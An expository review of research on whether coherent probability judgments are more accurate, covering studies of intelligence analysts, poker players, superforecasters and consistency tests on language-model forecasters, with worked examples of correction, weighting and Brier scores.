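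Least-squares correction lowers every number by the same amount, except those it sets to zero, so it can't improve a ranking. Averaging the analysts' judgments did improve the ranking, and larger groups' averages came closer to the right order. Averaging random numbers had no such benefit.

This is the best evidence in the experiment that the analysts had some knowledge to pool. If each analyst tends even slightly to rank the tribes correctly, averaging preserves that tendency while the scatter cancels. Random numbers have no shared tendency, so averaging them only brings the four probabilities closer together.

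But the knowledge may have been quite basic. The population shares alone have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the Bayesian answer, since they put only Conda and Dengo in the wrong order. A group whose members gave some weight to those shares would rank the tribes well without learning anything from the cues. The experiment also had only one detainee, so all the results depend on a single set of four right answers.

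### A right answer that assumes independent cues

The detainee is fictional, so he has no actual tribe to check the judgments against. The ground truth is instead calculated on the assumption that the cues are independent within each tribe. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not require this assumption, but defend it by noting that they found no sign that analysts took any dependence between cues into account.

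The independence assumption matters because the figures allow other answers. The detainee is employed but does not have high socioeconomic status. Among the Conda, 10% are employed and 10% lack high status, so if the two traits are independent, 1% have both. But if the employed Conda are exactly the ones without high status, 10% have both. In each of the other tribes, the percentage employed also equals the percentage without high status. If the two groups coincide in all four tribes, the correct answers change from 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31 to about 0.04, 0.07, 0.54 and 0.36. Such complete overlap is unlikely, but the analysts' figures did not rule it out.

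The order of the tribes would stay the same in this case, so an analyst's rank correlation would not change, but the MAE would. An analyst could therefore have been scored as less accurate for using a reasonable theory about employment and status.

A more general limitation is that accuracy in this experiment partly means coherence. The correct answers were calculated with Bayes' theorem, so they follow the rules of probability. An analyst whose probabilities sum to 1.65 must therefore be wrong, and correcting the sum removes that part of the error. When researchers instead score judgments against facts, such as who first walked on the moon or whether a share price rose, the correct answers are also coherent, but researchers can establish them without calculating probabilities. The analysts' 35% reduction in error therefore shows that coherentization helps when people are supposed to calculate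 probabilities. It is weaker evidence that coherentization helps when the difficulty is knowing the facts.

### A second test of ACH

In a later experiment, reported in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared ACH with a technique based on a factorized version of Bayes' theorem. Neither technique made people more accurate, and ACH made them less coherent. The researchers then tried many ways of correcting the probabilities and averaging them across people, and again found large gains in accuracy.

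*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants played analysts and judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. The group averages were more accurate before participants used ACH, and the difference grew with group size. One would expect this if ACH introduces an error that people share, since averaging doesn't remove shared errors.

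In the same experiment, ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated cues as separate pieces of evidence, and they did so even more when the researchers made the redundancy more obvious. This gives some support to the assumption behind the tribe experiment that analysts treat cues as independent. A coherence check on the final probabilities would miss this error, because someone who counts the same evidence twice can still give three probabilities that sum to 1.

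Karvetski and Mandel then used more realistic evidence, such as a report that a suspect was "likely" to be a gang member. Such words have no exact numerical meaning, so there was no right answer to score against, and the researchers measured coherence instead, as indirect evidence of whether ACH was likely to improve accuracy. Across 227 participants, ACH users were no more coherent than people who used no technique. The tribe experiment shows how indirect this evidence can be. The ACH group's greater incoherence came with slightly higher error, and after the correction removed the incoherence, the two groups were about equally accurate.

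### Turtle Island

Collins and colleagues reanalyzed four experiments, with 2,858 participants in total, that used a task in which coherence requires more than a correct sum. Participants read about an island with two species of turtle, Bayosians and Freqosians, which look the same but differ in how often they carry each form of two genes.

Suppose 60% of the turtles are Bayosians and the rest are Freqosians, and a gene has form E in 50% of Bayosians and 25% of Freqosians. The overall proportion with form E is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40. Bayosians with form E make up 0.30 of all turtles, so a turtle with form E has a 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 chance of being a Bayosian. Half the participants received the species proportions and the gene frequencies within each species, and judged the overall gene frequencies and the chances of each species given the gene. The other half received the figures that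 the first half judged, and judged the ones that the first half received.

These constraints are nonlinear because they multiply one probability by another, so the guarantee that correction reduces the error doesn't apply. Collins and colleagues believed that no one had applied the coherent approximation principle to such constraints before. To keep the calculation manageable, they corrected the conditional and unconditional probabilities separately.

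As before, the researchers applied the weights to corrected answers, so the results show the effect of the weights but not whether the correction itself helped. That would have been worth knowing, because the theorem doesn't cover this case.

Coherence weighting lowered the MAE by up to 38.0% compared with equal weighting, with the largest reduction coming from the linear difference function, a β of 10 and a group of 100. Like the best result for general-knowledge questions, this is the best of thousands of combinations of settings. But most of the other combinations also beat equal weighting, unlike in the tribe experiment.

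The difference probably comes from what the coherence check covered. In the tribe experiment, analysts counted as coherent if their four numbers summed to 1. In the Turtle Island problem, the numbers also had to satisfy Bayes' theorem. Someone who accepts the figures given for the turtles can be coherent only by getting the missing figures right, so checking coherence there is close to checking accuracy.

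Four participants answered 0.50 to every question, which satisfies all the equations, but their MAE was about 0.25. Under the exponential function with a β of 100, such a person keeps full weight, while someone with an incoherence distance of only 0.05 gets a weight of less than 0.01. Larger groups were more likely to include one of these participants. If one person in 350 answers this way, the chance of including at least one is about 7% in a group of 25 and about 25% in a group of 100. For participants who worked from the species to the genes, the strongest weights therefore gave slightly less accurate estimates in groups of 100 than in groups of 25. Collins and colleagues got the best results from strong weights in groups of about 10 to 25, or moderate weights in larger ones.

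Coherence on one part of the task was also somewhat informative about accuracy on the other. The researchers weighted people's conditional probabilities by how coherent their unconditional ones were, and vice versa. These weights were much less effective than weights based on the coherence of the answers being weighted. They still beat equal weighting most of the time, and did so more reliably than weights from unrelated topics had on the general-knowledge questions.

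### Coherence that produces accuracy and coherence that signals it

Collins and colleagues explain these patterns by proposing two routes from coherence to accuracy. On the causal route, the ability to be coherent helps produce accuracy, because people reach the right answer by applying the rules of probability to the information they have, as on Turtle Island. On the diagnostic route, coherence is only a sign that people know the facts, as with the moon landing.

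The distinction explains why coherence on one Turtle Island question was useful for weighting answers to another, since both questions call for the same skill. It is also the reason for the advice to space related questions apart when they test factual knowledge, but to keep them together when the answers follow from the rules of probability.

The Turtle Island data don't justify the word "causal", though. Coherent people were more accurate, but reading the figures carefully may have made them both coherent and accurate. A better test is to make people more coherent and see whether their accuracy improves. Mandel (2015) came close to this in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, giving 43 analysts similar problems before and immediately after brief instruction. Afterwards, their probabilities were more additive and agreed better with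 Bayes' theorem. On problems like these, agreeing with Bayes' theorem is much the same as being accurate, so the instruction may have improved both coherence and accuracy by teaching people how to do the calculation.

The tribe experiment fits neither route neatly. Analysts had to use the rules of probability, as the causal route requires, but giving coherent analysts more weight did not help. Making probabilities sum to 1 is only a small part of the calculation, and an analyst can do that while getting everything else wrong. On the causal route, coherence can be a good guide only if the check covers the steps where people go wrong, which here meant combining 12 cues with the population shares.

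A check that covered all those steps would make the analysts unnecessary, because anyone with the figures for the tribes or the turtles can calculate the answer directly. Coherence weighting is useful in practice only when people must supply some of the information themselves. Collins and colleagues give the example of forecasting, where people need to know what is driving events as well as how to combine that knowledge. A forecaster's coherence could reflect knowledge of the subject, skill with probabilities, or both, and we can't tell which from the incoherence distance alone.

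## Whether coherent people are also accurate

Anyone who wants to use coherence to choose or weight judges needs to know whether coherent people are more accurate than incoherent ones, but the dominance theorem doesn't show whether they are.

### Early studies that found no link

In *Coherence, Calibration, and Expertise in Judgmental Probability Forecasting*, Wright, Rowe and colleagues (1994) had 35 university students forecast the last three rounds of the 1989 World Snooker Championship. They found no relationship between a student's incoherence and calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

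*Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) compares a coherent but inaccurate judge to a meter rule that is really 99 cm long and so gives the same wrong measurement every time. It also describes a 1988 experiment in which researchers calculated the probabilities of compound events from people's answers about the parts. The calculated probabilities were no better calibrated than people's direct estimates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the calculation discards the direct estimate and uses the other answers unchanged, whereas projection adjusts all the answers.

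Calibration is also an incomplete measure of accuracy. Every snooker match has one winner, so a student who always gives each of the two players a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about snooker.

Collins and colleagues raise two further objections to the early studies. One is that the researchers squared the errors when measuring accuracy but averaged signed errors when measuring coherence, so positive and negative errors could cancel. If a person's probabilities for one set of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes sum to 1.3, and those for another set sum to 0.7, the average error is zero and the person looks coherent.

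The other objection is that the studies had too few participants. With 35 people, a true correlation of 0.2 would be statistically significant only about a fifth of the time.

### Estimating poker hands

In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test with known probabilities. In Texas hold'em poker, the dealer turns over three shared cards called the flop. Participants estimated how many of 1,000 flops would have certain features, and had at most 60 seconds for each question.

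Each set of questions covered three outcomes, exactly one of which had to occur. In one set, all three cards had the same rank, exactly two did, or all three ranks differed. The correct answers are about 2, 169 and 828 out of 1,000. Two other sets concerned suits and cards in a row. Participants also answered three equivalent sets about balls drawn from an urn.

After exclusions, the sample had 45 people who had never played poker, 37 who had played a little, and 186 experts from an online forum for professional players. For each set, the incoherence score was the difference between 1 and the sum of the three probabilities. The inaccuracy score was the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities and the correct values. Someone who answered 50, 300 and 750 for the ranks would score 0.10 for incoherence and about 0.26 for inaccuracy.

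Incoherence and inaccuracy scores are bound to be related if they come from the same answers. For example, if three probabilities that should sum to 1 instead sum to 1.10, their absolute errors must total at least 0.10. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared each person's incoherence on one set of answers with their inaccuracy on a different set, which gave 30 correlations for each group.

Coherent people were more accurate in all three groups. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was significantly positive in 25 of the 30 comparisons for novices, 16 for amateurs and 27 for experts, and never significantly negative. By the usual two-sided test, a correlation must reach about 0.29 to be significant with 45 novices, but only about 0.14 with 186 experts. Most of the novices' correlations were therefore at least moderate, while the experts' could have been smaller.

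Two other measures of incoherence gave weaker support. One counted errors such as rating three of a kind as more likely than three different suits, although three cards of the same rank always have different suits. Its average correlations with inaccuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.24. The other compared people's answers to card questions with their answers to matching ball questions, and its average correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.37. On both measures, only the experts' correlation was significant.

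Experts were more coherent and more accurate than the other groups, but expertise doesn't seem to explain the link between coherence and accuracy within each group. Novices showed the same link, and adjusting for recent poker experience or knowledge of gambling fallacies barely changed it. Experts also did no better with cards than with balls. Zhu and colleagues suggest the link arises because some people have more mental capacity or try harder, though they measured neither. Effort may matter more than exposure. Wright and colleagues cite a study in which blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, judged the frequency of hands no better than other people did.

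Coherence on other questions was more informative here than in the general-knowledge experiments, probably because all six sets required the same kind of reasoning, as the Turtle Island questions did.

### Accuracy from a few imagined cases

Zhu and colleagues explain the link with the Bayesian sampler, the model behind the coconut-shy example in the background section. If the outcome occurs in M of the N cases that a person imagines or remembers, the same hedge as in that example gives an estimate of

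(M + 1) / (N + 2).

The table applies this formula to the question about ranks and shows the average estimates.

| Cases imagined | All the same rank | Exactly two the same | All different | Sum | Total absolute error of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Correct values | 0.002 | 0.169 | 0.828 | 1 | 0 |

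Imagining more cases makes people's answers both more coherent and more accurate, because the hedge has less influence. If someone imagines N cases, their probabilities for three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to more than 1, by an average of 1/(N + 2). Individual answers also vary less around their averages as N grows.

The model produces a correlation between coherence and accuracy across people only if they imagine different numbers of cases. If everyone imagined ten, differences in coherence on one set would be due to luck and would not predict accuracy on another. Zhu and colleagues assumed that 70% of novices and amateurs imagine one case and the rest imagine ten, while 90% of experts imagine ten. They chose these numbers to make the model's output resemble the results, and they present the model as one possible explanation of the data.

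The model also assumes that people draw the cases they imagine from the true probabilities. Suppose a player remembers pairs so vividly that 40% of the flops they imagine contain one, when the correct figure is 17%. Imagining more flops will make this player more coherent, but will bring their estimate closer to 40%. Experience can also correct what people remember without making them imagine more cases, which would make them more accurate but no more coherent. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of doctors that found this pattern.

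### Why a real link can be hard to detect

Zhu and colleagues used the model to simulate the snooker study and a 2016 study by Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, who asked 125 professional economists about prostate cancer. For snooker, they measured accuracy by the number of correct predictions rather than by calibration. They also simulated people who answered at random.

| Study and measure of incoherence | Observed correlation | Correlation in the model | Correlation with random answers | Chance of a significant result in the model |
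|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snooker, union | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 94% |
| Snooker, intersection | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 89% |
| Snooker, disjunction | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 75% |
| Prostate cancer | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 21% |

The snooker measures compare three kinds of compound forecast with the simpler forecasts they should match. For two of the three kinds, even random answers produce a positive correlation between coherence and accuracy, because some of the same judgments determine both. The disjunction measure avoids this problem, so its correlation of 0.39 is the best evidence in the study. It suggests that coherence and accuracy were linked in the snooker data after all, but with 35 students the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.64.

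Collins and colleagues consider the snooker study too small, but in the simulations it had a good chance of finding a link between coherence and accuracy. The two conclusions differ because they assume links of different strengths. A sample of 35 is large enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 but not one of 0.2, and the observed correlation for the union measure was far below the model's.

The prostate cancer study measured incoherence with a single ratio of two estimates, which a person could get right by luck. The simulation also assumed that 90% of the economists imagined ten cases, which left few differences between people to detect. A study would need roughly 1,000 participants to detect a correlation of 0.09 four times out of five. A correlation that weak would also be nearly useless for choosing judges, since it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

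### Superforecasters

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested the reverse question, whether accurate people are coherent. It compared superforecasters with regular forecasters and undergraduates. The superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of participants in each year of a US government forecasting tournament on world events, and the regular forecasters came from the same tournament.

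One of their two surveys had five problems that require Bayes' theorem. In one, 1% of women who attend routine screening have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Respondents had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, which is about 8%. Forty percent of superforecasters came within one percentage point of the right answer, compared with 18% of regular forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. Superforecasters did better on the other four problems too.

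Superforecasters who got a problem wrong were usually as far off as everyone else who got it wrong. More superforecasters knew or applied Bayes' theorem, but those who didn't showed little sign of a better intuition for probability. Those who knew the theorem may have learned it through forecasting, in which case practice improved both their accuracy and their coherence. Superforecasters also worked in teams, while the regular forecasters worked alone and had no training in probability.

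Mellers and colleagues combined the coherence results with measures of how precisely and consistently people interpreted phrases such as "almost certain". The combined scores correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 and 0.60 in the two surveys. These correlations don't isolate coherence, and comparing an elite group with much weaker ones tends to produce a larger correlation than would be found among ordinary forecasters.

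Mellers and colleagues suggest that coherence and accuracy are more closely related among experts, which might explain why earlier studies found so little relation between the two. The poker study doesn't support this suggestion. On its main measure, the average correlation was higher for novices than for experts, though not significantly.

### A questionnaire that measures coherence

Ho and colleagues developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which tests how well people understand and apply the rules of probability, such as the rule that an event can't be more likely to happen by March than by December of the same year. An analyst can give people this test before asking them the questions of interest, whereas the incoherence distance is calculated from contradictions in the forecasts themselves.

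In three forecasting tournaments, people who scored higher on the scale were more accurate, and their scores explained accuracy better than any other personal characteristic the researchers measured. A conference poster by Ho and Budescu reports that scores had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy among 243 users of the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. The correlations were lower for numeracy and for cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it.

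With a correlation of 0.41, coherence accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of people in the top half on coherence would also be in the top half on accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Coherence is therefore useful for choosing a panel but gives little assurance that any one member is accurate.

Some of the correlation between coherence and accuracy may reflect general ability. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicts accuracy. A coherence scale that predicts accuracy better than tests of numeracy or intelligence could still overlap with them, so outperforming them doesn't show how much predictive power it adds to theirs.

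Mellers and colleagues cite correlations of 0.23 between intelligence and forecasting accuracy and 0.28 between intelligence and coherence. If those figures held for the Good Judgment Open users, adjusting for intelligence would lower the scale's correlation with accuracy only from 0.41 to about 0.37. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different people and different tests of coherence.

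Adjusting for a broader measure of ability could leave a much weaker correlation between coherence and accuracy. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) collected 20 scores from tests of reasoning and numeracy, including the coherence scale. A combined score correlated at about 0.7 with forecasting accuracy in samples of 170 and 1,194 people. If the coherence scale correlated at 0.5 with a combined score like this one, adjusting for that score would reduce the scale's correlation with accuracy from 0.41 to about 0.10.

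Merkle and colleagues also selected a shorter set of tests, which took 17 minutes instead of 103 and still had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy. The set included cognitive reflection, numeracy and vocabulary, but not the coherence scale. The omission doesn't contradict Ho and colleagues, because Merkle and colleagues chose the tests that revealed the most about general ability per minute, not the ones that best predicted forecasting accuracy.

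### Trading coherence for accuracy

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that people with limited time and mental capacity often have to choose between coherence and accuracy. In one of his examples, a person uses clues, such as whether each city has an airport, to judge which of two cities is larger. In the table, a higher score suggests a larger city, and the most reliable clue comes first.

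| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A simple rule is to go down the list and stop at the first clue that favors one city. This ranks C above B and B above A, which is consistent but ignores A's lead on the last three clues. A more careful rule is to stop only when one city is ahead by two clues. This ranks A above B and B above C, but also C above A, which is impossible. Thorstad expects the careful rule to be more accurate in general because one unusual clue can't decide the answer. He also argues that people do better with several methods suited to different problems, even though these sometimes give contradictory answers.

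He supports these claims with examples rather than measured error rates. The poker results seem to count against him, since the more coherent participants were also more accurate despite the time limit. But comparing people can hide a trade-off that each of them faces. People who spend more on housing often spend more on cars too, because they have more money, but paying more rent still leaves each of them less for a car. Similarly, capable or motivated people may be better at both coherence and accuracy, while each person still has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

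The Bayesian sampler contains such a trade-off. Suppose a player has time to imagine only one flop and uses it to answer all three questions about ranks. The table shows the player's answers if the imagined flop has three different ranks. The last column gives the average squared distance from the correct probabilities across every flop the player might have imagined.

| Method | All the same rank | Exactly two the same | All different | Average squared error |
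|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what was imagined | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.285 |
| Hedge | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.238 |
| Hedge, then let an analyst correct the answers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.201 |

Hedging makes the player more accurate but less coherent, as Thorstad would expect. The analyst's correction then restores coherence and improves accuracy further. The player has to answer all three questions but doesn't have to make the answers agree. Thorstad accepts that moving a finished set of probabilities towards the nearest coherent set improves accuracy. His trade-off concerns the methods people use to reach their answers, which the correction doesn't change.

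The trade-off is a better argument against coherence weighting. The hedged answers have an incoherence distance of about 0.19, so with the exponential function and a β of 10, the hedging player gets a weight of about 0.15. A player who reports the imagined flop gets a weight of 1, despite being less accurate on average. The poker correlations suggest that differences in ability or effort usually outweigh this effect, but they don't rule it out among people with equal ability and effort.

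## Consistency tests on language models that forecast

When a language model gives a probability that a party will win an election in 2028, nobody can score the answer for years. But researchers can ask the model several related questions today and check whether its answers are coherent (most of these studies say "consistent"). They can also test directly whether coherence can stand in for accuracy by comparing the two on questions whose outcomes are already known.

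### Correcting and averaging GPT-5.1's forecasts

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast 1,587 questions about markets, politics, sports and other subjects. For each question, a second model wrote related ones, including its complement, a list of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next, such as winning by at least five points and winning by at least one. GPT-5.1 answered every question separately.

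The model's answers were often far from coherent. The root-mean-square gap between 1 and the sum of the probabilities was 0.22 for a question and its complement, and 0.47 for a list of alternatives. The effect on these gaps of lowering every probability by about 5% implies that the lists originally summed to about 1.28 on average and the complementary pairs to about 1.03. The larger excess for lists resembles the unpacking effect in people.

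The table shows how several ways of adjusting the forecasts changed the Brier score on the original questions and the violation of the rules that probabilities must sum to 1. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% |
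| Train a second model to revise the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
| Same, with no reward for coherence | −9.7% | −52% |
| Same, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Same, with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |

Correction alone improved accuracy by less than half as much as averaging alone, and neither method gave coherent forecasts more weight. In the third row, GPT-5.1 made its forecasts perfectly coherent and they became less accurate, which is direct evidence against treating coherence as accuracy.

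Yuan and colleagues warn that projection can make an individual forecast less accurate. The dominance theorem covers only the total error across a set of related questions. It doesn't guarantee the 2.8% gain in the table, because the researchers scored only the original questions, not the ones added to check them.

The gain may be small partly because the added questions produced worse forecasts, and least squares gives these the same weight as the original forecasts. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their complements, although both questions in each pair concern the same event.

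The second model did best. The researchers trained it on questions with known outcomes to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a set of related questions and then revise the forecasts. They rewarded it for accuracy, coherence and staying close to the original forecasts. Accuracy did not change significantly when they removed the reward for coherence or replaced the related questions with repeated runs of the same one, but it did when they removed the reasoning. The improvement in accuracy therefore seems to have come from known outcomes and GPT-5.1's reasoning, while the reward for coherence mainly made the forecasts more coherent. Even this model's advantage over a plain average of ten runs was not statistically significant.

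### Betting against 15 models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. They divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked the model for the probability of each of the 14 events that combine one, two or three of the ranges. They then computed the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked.

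In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock falling by up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to it rising by less than one, and 0.8167 to either happening. The first two probabilities sum to only 0.7833. Someone who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the two outcomes and a third against their combination makes (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about $0.011, whatever the stock does. Shifting each of the three probabilities by the same 0.011 would make them coherent. In general, the guaranteed profit equals the largest change to any single probability when the changes are chosen to keep that largest change as small as possible. The incoherence distance instead combines all the changes.

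Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings of the 15 models by profit and by Brier score were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Part of this correlation is built in because both measures use the same answers, so it supports using coherence as a substitute for accuracy less strongly than it appears to. A profit of 0.20 means that at least one of the 14 probabilities must move by 0.20 to make the set coherent. That correction would lower the average Brier score by at least 0.20²/14, or about 0.003, whatever happened to the stocks, and the Brier scores span only 0.019. The poker study avoided this problem by comparing coherence on one set of questions with accuracy on another.

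Some of the models may also have seen the stock returns during training. A model that had memorized every outcome would be perfectly coherent and accurate, so any memorization would strengthen the correlation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* argues that leaks of later information make many accuracy results for these models hard to trust. The Brier scores here suggest that no model had memorized much, and GPT-OSS-120B was released before the test period.

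A high coherence score doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Someone who ignored the data and gave each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25 would be perfectly coherent, but their Brier score over the 14 events would be 0.214 whatever happened. That is slightly better than the worst model's score and would rank close to last for accuracy.

A model's incoherence also depends on how researchers ask the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single query, its incoherence almost disappeared. Adding an irrelevant remark could increase incoherence by an order of magnitude. In one of the most harmful remarks, a user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but gave a "gut" estimate of 70%. A comparison between models is therefore fair only if researchers ask every model in the same way, and a different way of asking might change the ranking.

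This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency scores for most of the models it tested. It measured consistency among the probabilities a model gave to the possible outcomes of a single event, which are easier to reconcile if the model sees them together.

Averaging five answers from GPT-OSS-120B made them only slightly more coherent, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Its incoherence was therefore mostly systematic. For GPT-5.1, averaging ten runs reduced the squared gap by 76% for complementary pairs but only 21% for lists of alternatives, so noise explains much of the incoherence in pairs but little of it in lists.

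### The first test against later outcomes

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues introduced the idea of comparing models' coherence with how accurate their forecasts later proved. They tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles.

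GPT-4o turned these questions into related sets. From "A" and "B", for example, it wrote "A and B" and "A or B". Combining a question about a rocket company with one about rice production would be strange, so a model rated how relevant the questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the highest-rated combinations. Another check discarded sets without the intended logical relation. Each forecaster then answered the questions separately.

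To price a contradiction, Paleka and colleagues imagined a trader betting against the forecaster in a market that pays according to the logarithmic score. If the forecaster gives A a probability of a and "not A" a probability of b, the trader can guarantee a profit of

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which should total 1, allow a profit of about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1 but allow a profit of about 0.057. Under the logarithmic measure, an error of a few percentage points counts for more near 0 or 1.

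By this standard, o1-mini failed more than half of the complement checks. The table shows how each type of incoherence correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The third column, which is worked out from the rule, shows whether a forecaster who always answers 0.5 would pass.

| Rule | Site questions | News questions | Always 0.5 passes? |
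|---|---|---|---|
| A and "not A" sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| If A implies B, A is no more probable than B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| A plus B equals "A and B" plus "A or B" | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| "A and B" lies within its limits | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| "A or B" lies within its limits | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| A equals its average given B and given "not B", weighted by their probabilities | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
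| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The three checks that a forecaster who always answers 0.5 would fail have an average correlation of 0.70 on the news questions, compared with 0.03 for the other seven. On the site questions, the averages are 0.63 and 0.41. Ten checks are too few to establish a general rule, but the difference makes sense because a model can pass the easier checks by hedging, while the product rule requires probabilities that fit together at several levels.

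The overall correlations are weaker than the best single ones. They come from eight models, each used with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers excluded any forecaster that did worse than random guessing. Much of the relationship may also reflect general ability. The same forecasters' error rates on a standard knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for coherence. Coherence has the advantage of requiring no answer key.

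These correlations compare whole forecasters. They may help someone choose between two models, but they don't show which of one model's forecasts to believe.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by forcing it to be coherent. Their system generated related questions, corrected the answers and kept the corrected forecast for the original question. They repeated this up to four times with GPT-4o-mini, checking complements, paraphrases or the rule about averaging over B and "not B". The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

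This result is compatible with the theorem, because the system scored only one question from each set. The corrections can also be inconsistent with one another. If three successive paraphrases get probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, correcting the first with the second gives about 0.55, while correcting the second with the third gives about 0.65.

### A logarithmic measure for beliefs and experts

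The trader's profit from a pair of complements is identical to the incoherence that Hess and Levine measure with the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, the matching distance for the logarithmic score. For a stated probability p and a corrected one y, the divergence is

y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)).

For probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01, the nearest coherent pair by this measure is about 0.97 and 0.03, whereas least squares gives 0.94 and 0.06. The logarithmic correction stays closer to the more extreme number, so it suits a forecaster whose extreme answers can be trusted.

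Hess and Levine apply the same idea to merging experts. If several experts judge one event, the measure takes the geometric average of their odds. Swapping y and p gives the plain average of their probabilities instead. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the combined probabilities are 0.27 and 0.30, respectively. Suppose each expert reports how often an event happened in a separate set of trials, and the analyst weights each expert by the number of trials. Hess and Levine prove that the swapped version then gives the most likely underlying probabilities.

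Hess and Levine also point out that when all the experts' statements go in one list, an expert can gain influence by repeating the same information in another form. If one expert gives A a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.7, least squares produces 0.55. If the first expert adds that "not A" has a probability of 0.6, which already follows from the 0.4, the result drops to 0.50 because that expert now has two entries in the list. Hess and Levine avoid this by measuring, for each expert, how far the merged forecast is from all the claims whose probabilities follow from that expert's statements, then dividing the total by the number of those claims.

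Their other application is finding out what a language model believes, which may differ from what it writes. They build on a method by Burns and colleagues (2022), who trained a probe, a simple function that turns a model's internal activity into a probability. The probe gives a claim a probability of a and its complement b, and training minimizes

(a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)².

The first term penalizes incoherence, and the second penalizes indecision. Hess and Levine propose extending the first term to several probes and many related claims, with paraphrases of each claim. They suggest that if the probes nearly agree on a coherent set, we might say that the model has beliefs about those claims. Agreement between probes would not show that the beliefs are true.

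### Training on coherence alone

Researchers can also train a model to be coherent without giving it correct answers, a method the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls consistency training. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* suggests using it for tasks such as advising on experiment design, where feedback comes only after someone runs the experiment. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists it alongside debate as a way to supervise AI on questions that people can't easily judge.

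The simplest version fails because a model can avoid contradictions without learning anything. It could pass seven of the ten checks in the table by answering 0.5 every time. The second term in the probe's formula prevents this by adding a penalty of 0.25 when both claims get 0.5. But the term also penalizes 0.5 when that is the correct probability, as it is for a fair coin.

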